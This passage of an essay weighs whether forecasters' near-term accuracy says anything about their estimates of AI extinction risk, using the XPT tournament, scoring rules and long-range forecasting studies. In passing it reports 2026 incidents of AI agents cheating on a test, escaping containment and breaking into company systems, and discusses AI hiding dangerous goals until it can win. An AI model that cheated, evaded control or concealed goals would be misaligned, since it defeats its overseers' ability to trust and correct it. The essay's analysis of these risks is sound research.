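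*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' views, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but the median among the fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores was 3%. For extinction from AI, the median was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth.

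This appears to support the skeptical camp, though the consensus may be wrong. If every superforecaster had the same blind spot, a participant who shared it would score well, and one who noticed it would have to predict the superforecasters' mistaken answer to score as well.

The link with lower risk estimates could also arise without any difference in skill. Suppose all participants predicted each group's median by assuming that others agree with them. The median estimates of extinction from AI were about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. A participant whose own estimate is 1% would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the experts. A participant at 20% would be wrong by factors of 50 and about 7, and so would score much worse despite using the same method.

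Details of the scores support this objection. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters had discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored higher because they knew their colleagues' habits, not because they understood the risks better.

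Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast short-range events more accurately, but it doesn't show that they are better at judging outcomes in 2100. If skill explained why the high scorers were less worried, we would expect accurate short-range forecasters to tend to be less worried too, and FRI found no such tendency. That test was too weak for the null result to refute the skill explanation. Still, the null result and the mechanical effect of a low consensus together leave little reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk just because people who predicted others' opinions well gave low ones.

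### Were these the right people, and did they try?

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction, and to use cash prizes to help them converge on good forecasts. They failed to converge on most of the risks, and critics soon asked whether the people or the format was to blame.

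One complaint is that the experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. A commenter on FRI's announcement also noted that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters had dropped out, and suggested that those who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas, including arguments that humanity could go extinct.

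Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that selection could also have worked the other way. The most worried experts may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks than take part. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He was less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. That is limited reassurance, since those surveys may have attracted the same sorts of people.

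The quality of the discussion varied too. Several participants later complained about low effort and about impossible answers, such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050. One commented on FRI's announcement that a single pandemic forecast had taken him about 90 minutes, and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and he thought groups of three to five would have worked better.

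These accounts describe only how some participants experienced the tournament. According to Clancy's study, respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Karger's main reply is that even the longer, more focused discussions in the 2023 follow-up hardly changed anyone's views. He asked whether critics really thought 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

That is a good answer to the claim that the camps disagree only because they haven't listened to each other. It does less to defend the accuracy test, which uses the tournament's original forecasts. Careless answers add noise to both accuracy scores and risk estimates, and noise usually pushes a correlation towards zero. So if the critics are right that participants made little effort, the null result is even weaker evidence about whether skilled forecasters share a view of extinction.

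The wording of the questions may also matter. In a survey of the public, FRI found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. An FRI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, argued to a commenter that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would greatly change the estimates. He has a point about the level of risk, but the wording matters for comparing accurate and inaccurate forecasters only if it shifts some people's estimates more than others'.

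### What could the 2030 questions add?

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. FRI can then check whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions do well again. If they do, their scores probably reflect a lasting skill. If they don't, the quartiles in the first test may mostly reflect luck, and we would learn little from their views on extinction about what skilled forecasters believe.

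FRI also wants to know whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. A clear link would be more relevant than one based on two-year forecasts, and FRI plans to compare accuracy over both periods with accuracy on questions that resolve in 2050. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending methods based on track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

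Some of the 2030 questions come closer to what the camps disagree about, such as those on the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. These forecasts depend on how much AI changes the economy, a factor in the gap in the survey after the tournament. Other questions will hardly separate the groups. For example, experts and superforecasters both predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

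The sharpest published difference between experts and superforecasters is on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. The question relies on one man's judgment of a disputed term, and it tests forecasts of when AGI will arrive rather than what it will do.

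## What can near-term accuracy say about tail risk?

FRI's test found almost no relationship between accuracy in the XPT and estimates of extinction risk, but it was too weak to be conclusive. An existential catastrophe is a tail risk, the risk of a rare and extreme outcome, and nobody has a record of forecasting those. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks or incidents is relevant to extinction risk only if those forecasts test part of the reasoning behind an estimate of catastrophe, or the habits of thought that produced it.

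### The steps to a catastrophe

AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century only if powerful AI arrives, it pursues harmful ends or serves people who do, no one stops it, and the damage is permanent. We can estimate the overall risk by multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers in this table are invented, but their products roughly match the median estimates in FRI's 2023 project. Both groups in that project thought very capable AI was likely by 2100.

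| Step | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| It pursues harmful ends, or people use it for them | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The damage is permanent | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| All four | 20% | 0.11% | 180 |

These two people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of 180. None of that difference comes from the arrival of powerful AI, the one step on which they agree. Most resolved forecasts are about the speed of progress, so they mainly test that step.

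There is some evidence on the other steps, but very few scored forecasts. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means their developer would forbid, though wanting to cheat on a test is very different from wanting to overpower humanity. The agents' escape also showed that containment can fail, but people stopped them, as both camps would probably have expected with 2026 models. No resolved forecast tests whether the damage from a much larger disaster would be permanent.

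Errors about speed therefore have a limited effect on a skeptic's estimate. Suppose the skeptic in the table had given powerful AI only a 45% chance of arriving by 2100, which would make the overall risk 0.056%. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, the estimate would rise to 0.125%, still far below the concerned forecaster's 20%.

The estimate could rise further if the date of arrival affects the later steps. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2080 may have assumed that people would have fifty years to learn to control it. If it arrives in 2030 instead, they might raise the chance that nobody stops it from 10% to 30%, which would triple their estimate of the overall risk. The relevance of a forecast about speed to the risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster was counting on that extra time.

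### How much do quiet years tell us?

Each year without a catastrophe counts very slightly against the concerned camp. If the annual risk h is constant, the total risk over the 75 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − (1 − h)^75, so a total of 20% implies an h of about 0.3%. At that rate, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 97%, compared with almost 100% for someone who puts the risk near zero. Ten such years would therefore favour the near-zero estimate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03.

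A reader who began with even odds between the two views would end the decade 50.7% confident in the lower estimate. Even if humanity reached 2100 safely, the likelihood ratio favoring the lower estimate would be only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, because the concerned forecaster also thought survival was more likely than not.

Quiet years are much stronger evidence against extreme estimates. A 99% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 6% a year. At that rate, ten quiet years would have a 54% chance, so they would favour the near-zero estimate by a factor of 1.85.

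Few concerned people think the risk is spread evenly over time, though. If the danger begins when powerful AI arrives, quiet years should be counted from then rather than from the date of the forecast, because earlier years have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose powerful AI arrives at the start of 2030 and someone expects a 20% risk of catastrophe, all of it in the following ten years. Four quiet years before 2030 would be no evidence against them, but surviving the 2030s would provide the full ratio of 1.25.

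In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. If superintelligence has arrived by 2035 and humanity is fine, that would be some evidence against the scenario's account of the danger. If superintelligence hasn't arrived, that would be evidence against its timeline, but its account of the danger would remain untested.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with nuclear war. No nuclear war occurred between 1997 and 2022, but we can observe only one history, so we can't know whether the annual risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. Those 25 years still provide some evidence. If the annual risk were 5%, the chance of no nuclear war in that time would be 28%, so its absence favours a negligible risk over a 5% risk by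 a factor of about 3.6. If the annual risk were 1%, the chance would be 78% and the factor would fall to 1.3.

An existential catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence. Given FRI's median estimates of 20% and 0.12%, it would favour the concerned group by a factor of about 170, but this evidence would be useless in practice because probably nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Why better scoring doesn't solve the problem

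Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none happens, each question favours the lower forecast by a ratio of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 330 independent questions to favour it by 20 to 1. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the general warning that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score. Existential catastrophe can't supply a large sample, because there is only one planet and so only one outcome to observe.

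The choice of score matters more if a disaster does happen. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who said 0.1% would get 0.998 and the one who said 1% would get 0.980, so they would look about equally bad. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It would be 6.9 for the first forecaster and 4.6 for the second, a gap that reflects the tenfold difference between their probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score because it severely penalizes people for dismissing a disaster that then occurs. But until a disaster happens, we can't learn much more from it than from the Brier score, since both are calculated from the same record of no disasters.

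Forecasts of how bad things could get have a deeper problem, which is that two of them can have almost the same expected score even though their tails are completely different. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* for all proper scoring rules, those under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

In an invented example, two people forecast how many deaths AI accidents will cause next year. Adam expects about ten and rules out more than 10,000. Beth agrees, except that she gives a one-in-a-million chance to 8 billion deaths. Her expected toll is therefore about 8,010, roughly 800 times his. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for forecasts of quantities, adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome at every possible threshold, and is measured here in deaths. Whichever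 of them is right, the other's expected score is worse by only 0.008 of a death. The ordinary variation in accidents from year to year would hide a difference that small.

The proof uses the same kind of blend. It mixes a small share, λ, of a forecast F into a forecast G, where F has a much heavier tail, meaning it gives far more probability to extreme outcomes. If G is correct, the blend's expected score is worse than G's by at most λ / (1 − λ) times a fixed number, so the penalty approaches zero as λ does. But however small λ is, F still contributes most of the blend's probability for sufficiently extreme outcomes. In the example, cutting Beth's one-in-a-million chance to one in a billion would make the penalty even smaller, but her worst case would still be 8 billion deaths. Scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same limitation.

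This result concerns properties of a whole distribution, such as the worst possible outcome or how quickly the tail thins out, so it doesn't show that estimates of extinction are meaningless. An estimate like "20% by 2100" is a probability for one event, which an ordinary score can handle in principle. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that less extreme properties are easier to score. For example, forecasters could predict the level of annual AI-related losses that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and after enough years we could check whether losses exceeded the predicted level in about 5% of them. Going from those losses to extinction would still require a theory of how one leads to the other.

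In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoffs vary. They argue that most real-world exposures are vanilla, and that rare shocks and errors in people's models affect vanilla exposures much more than binaries. For example, two forecasters might both give a 90% chance every year to an AI-assisted theft of over $100 million, and so build identical records. But one might expect thefts of around $200 million, while the other expects that one will eventually bring down a national banking system. Nobody could tell from their records which of them understood the danger better.

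The distinction applies less directly to extinction, which is a yes-or-no event. It matters more when someone cites a record of predicting incidents as evidence that they understand catastrophe, because predicting that something will go wrong is different from predicting how far the harm will spread.

### Forecasts that ran for decades

The best way to find out whether forecasting skill lasts would be to score many old long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), with forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for existing studies and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

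Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The forecasts usually had no simple baseline for comparison, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent exercises never checked their results.

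Superforecasters' track records don't fill this gap, because most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the original superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser. That is less than a hundredth of the time left until 2100. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of his review, quotes him as saying that the project's results are at least compatible with the possibility that superforecasters' accuracy declines "fairly slowly" over longer periods. A former prediction-market trader replied that the question has no general answer, because some facts about the distant future are easy to predict and others are hopeless.

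The study by Tetlock and colleagues supports the trader's view. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and those asked in 1997 also did so for changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could be scored in 2022.

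Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation more accurately than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also declined about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

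The evidence is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results probably exaggerate how predictable the world is. The forecasters had to choose among 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, a skeptic at 0.1% and one at 4% would both round to 0%.

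Still, the study is good evidence that foresight over 25 years is possible in some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation may be easier to forecast than border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas the politics of borders has fewer reliable rules. AI catastrophe seems closer to border changes, because researchers have no settled theory of how a very powerful AI would behave and no past cases to learn from.

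The study's forecasts of nuclear war are even more relevant. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years and an 11% chance within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. Since there was no nuclear war, the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing who had forecast better so far didn't help choose between the long-range estimates. In the XPT, the short-range forecasts were similar and the long-range ones were very different, so the short-range results couldn't show which long-range forecasts were better either.

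The specialists' good scores also depended on luck, in that no nuclear war happened before 2007. If one had, their Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Whenever experts dismiss a danger more firmly than other people do, one disaster can reverse the rankings. The same would be true of AI skeptics, which is one reason an excellent record before a disaster would tell us little about whether one is coming.

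Long-range forecasts can also go wrong because of arithmetic. A constant 10% risk every five years adds up to a 41% risk over 25, but people who gave at least 10% for the first five years usually didn't raise their later forecasts that much. They might not have thought the risk was constant. But if people tend to stick too closely to their first number, even someone who judges the next five years perfectly could greatly underestimate the risk over the rest of the century.

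Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics, and suggests that good short-range forecasters might therefore do well over longer periods too. It also warns that errors in long-range forecasts often share a cause. For example, the pandemic probably upset many predictions people made in 2015 on quite different subjects.

### When surprise at AI progress counts against skeptics

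Near-term errors are most worth taking seriously when they undermine a specific premise. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that short-range questions help only if they cover real precursors of the long-range risk. It recommends groups of indicators that are each strongly correlated with the long-range outcome but only weakly with one another. AI beating another benchmark is usually too strongly correlated with the other indicators, and often too weakly correlated with the long-range outcome.

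Some skeptics do base their low estimates of risk on an expectation of slow progress. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will advance slowly enough for institutions to adapt and a 10% chance that it will advance too fast. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second, so her overall estimate is 0.49%. If a few years of surprisingly fast progress persuade her that the two cases are equally likely, her estimate rises to 2.05%, and she no longer belongs to the skeptical camp. Another skeptic, Dan, thinks the risk is 0.49% however fast AI advances. The same surprise should leave his estimate unchanged, even if his forecasts of progress were as bad as Carol's.

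So the argument against skeptics is valid if their estimates would be much higher assuming fast progress, and if they were surprised by the kind of progress they were relying on not to happen. The available numbers suggest the typical skeptic falls between Carol and Dan. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI was only about four times as high when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Being completely wrong about the speed of progress could justify an increase of that size, but it wouldn't bring them close to 20%.

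Skeptics can reply that they were relying on slow change in the world, which benchmark scores don't measure. FRI's skeptics did expect a long delay between very capable AI and AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future. METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, supports the idea that impressive systems can take a while to become useful. But AI companies' revenue also grew much faster than forecasters expected, so the reply is weaker than it would be if they had underestimated only benchmark progress.

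A forecaster may have underestimated AI progress because they assume that the future will resemble the present, and the same assumption could explain why they think extinction is so unlikely. If so, the assumption's failure on AI progress is some reason to distrust it on extinction.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete. "No change" is a much better assumption for unprecedented events than for benchmarks, so a skeptic who used it for both made a mistake about benchmarks but not necessarily about extinction. The argument is stronger against a skeptic who kept assuming little change after several years of rapid progress, because that suggests a failure to learn from evidence rather than a reasonable starting point.

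### When missing harms count against the concerned

The concerned camp's theory also makes predictions about events short of a catastrophe. If training tends to produce AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and those systems are hard to control, then more capable systems should cause more serious trouble. If systems keep becoming more capable and this trouble doesn't appear, the theory should lose support.

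Reaching new levels of capability without a serious loss of control can be much stronger evidence than years without a catastrophe. Suppose the theory gives a 50% chance of a serious loss of control at each of four successive levels, while a rival theory gives 10%. Each level passed without one favours the rival by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. If the outcomes at each level are independent, all four together favour it by a factor of more than 10. Ten years without a catastrophe favoured the rival by a factor of only 1.03, because nobody had expected a catastrophe in any particular year.

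An inference from missing harms is valid only if people said beforehand which harms they expected and at what level of capability. Companies must also have used the systems widely enough for the harms to occur, outsiders must be able to see them, and precautions must not be the reason they are missing. Concerned people have rarely made predictions bold enough to meet these conditions. For example, FRI's concerned group gave only a 17% chance to a sudden, large AI disaster by 2030, so the absence of one would hardly count against them.

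The more worried camp can also reply that the missing harms are irrelevant. A capable system with dangerous goals might behave well while people could still switch it off, and act on those goals only once it was strong enough to win. On that view, we should expect years of good behaviour. This is coherent, but anyone who holds that good behaviour isn't evidence against the theory can't count bad behaviour as evidence for it, because an observation can raise someone's estimate only if its absence would lower it. The two changes don't have to be equal, so a rare incident may raise the estimate a lot while each quiet month lowers it a little.

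The missing-harms argument has mixed support so far. The expected wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive, which should make people less confident in theories of how AI would be misused to manipulate elections. But its absence is only weak evidence about whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own. On that question, the 2026 incidents count against the argument, because agents broke into real companies' systems sooner than the few forecasters on Metaculus had expected. The missing-harms argument therefore doesn't apply to harms of this kind, though the concerned camp's most serious predictions are still untested.

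### Forecasters' reliability and the state of the world

An event can change a reasonable estimate of the risk of catastrophe even if nobody predicted it and no forecaster's score changes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. She judges that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face had a 30% chance of happening by 2026 if so, and a 10% chance if not. After the attack, her estimate should rise to (0.1 × 0.3) / ((0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.1)) = 25%, whatever either camp forecast.

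Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger from AI. If skeptics turned out to be better at forecasting the price of hydrogen, their average score would improve, but that wouldn't be evidence that AI is safer. And an event that both camps thought equally likely can't separate their records, but it can still change their estimates of the danger. For example, FRI's groups gave similar probabilities to AI reliably writing long bug-free programs before 2030. If that happens, their relative scores will barely change, but anyone who thinks that skilled programming makes AI more dangerous should become more worried.

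A camp's reliability matters when readers can't assess the arguments themselves and must decide how much to trust each side. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 20%, so her own estimate is about 10%. She then learns that resolved questions about AI progress favour the concerned forecaster by 4 to 1. If that record were equally strong evidence about who is right on catastrophe, she would give the concerned forecaster 80% of the weight and raise her estimate to 16%. If it were no evidence, she would stay at 10%. If she counts it as a quarter as much evidence, by raising the ratio of 4 to the power of 1/4, her estimate rises to about 12%.

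Nobody has measured how much weight to give a camp's near-term record when judging its tail-risk estimates. The decades-long forecasts suggest that it depends on the subject, and the table of steps suggests that a record on the speed of AI progress alone should get fairly little weight. A record on loss-of-control incidents would deserve more, but neither camp has much of one yet.

The two kinds of evidence are also harder to separate than the example of the reader suggests. Her 30% and 10% were her own judgments, and a skeptic might have said the incident was equally likely either way. People with a good record of interpreting AI developments are probably better at judging such probabilities, so near-term accuracy matters indirectly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* expects the most useful forecasters to be those who revise their beliefs well over short periods, rather than those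 who see furthest ahead. They could help governments and companies respond to warning signs over the next one to five years, even if their forecasts for 2100 are wrong.
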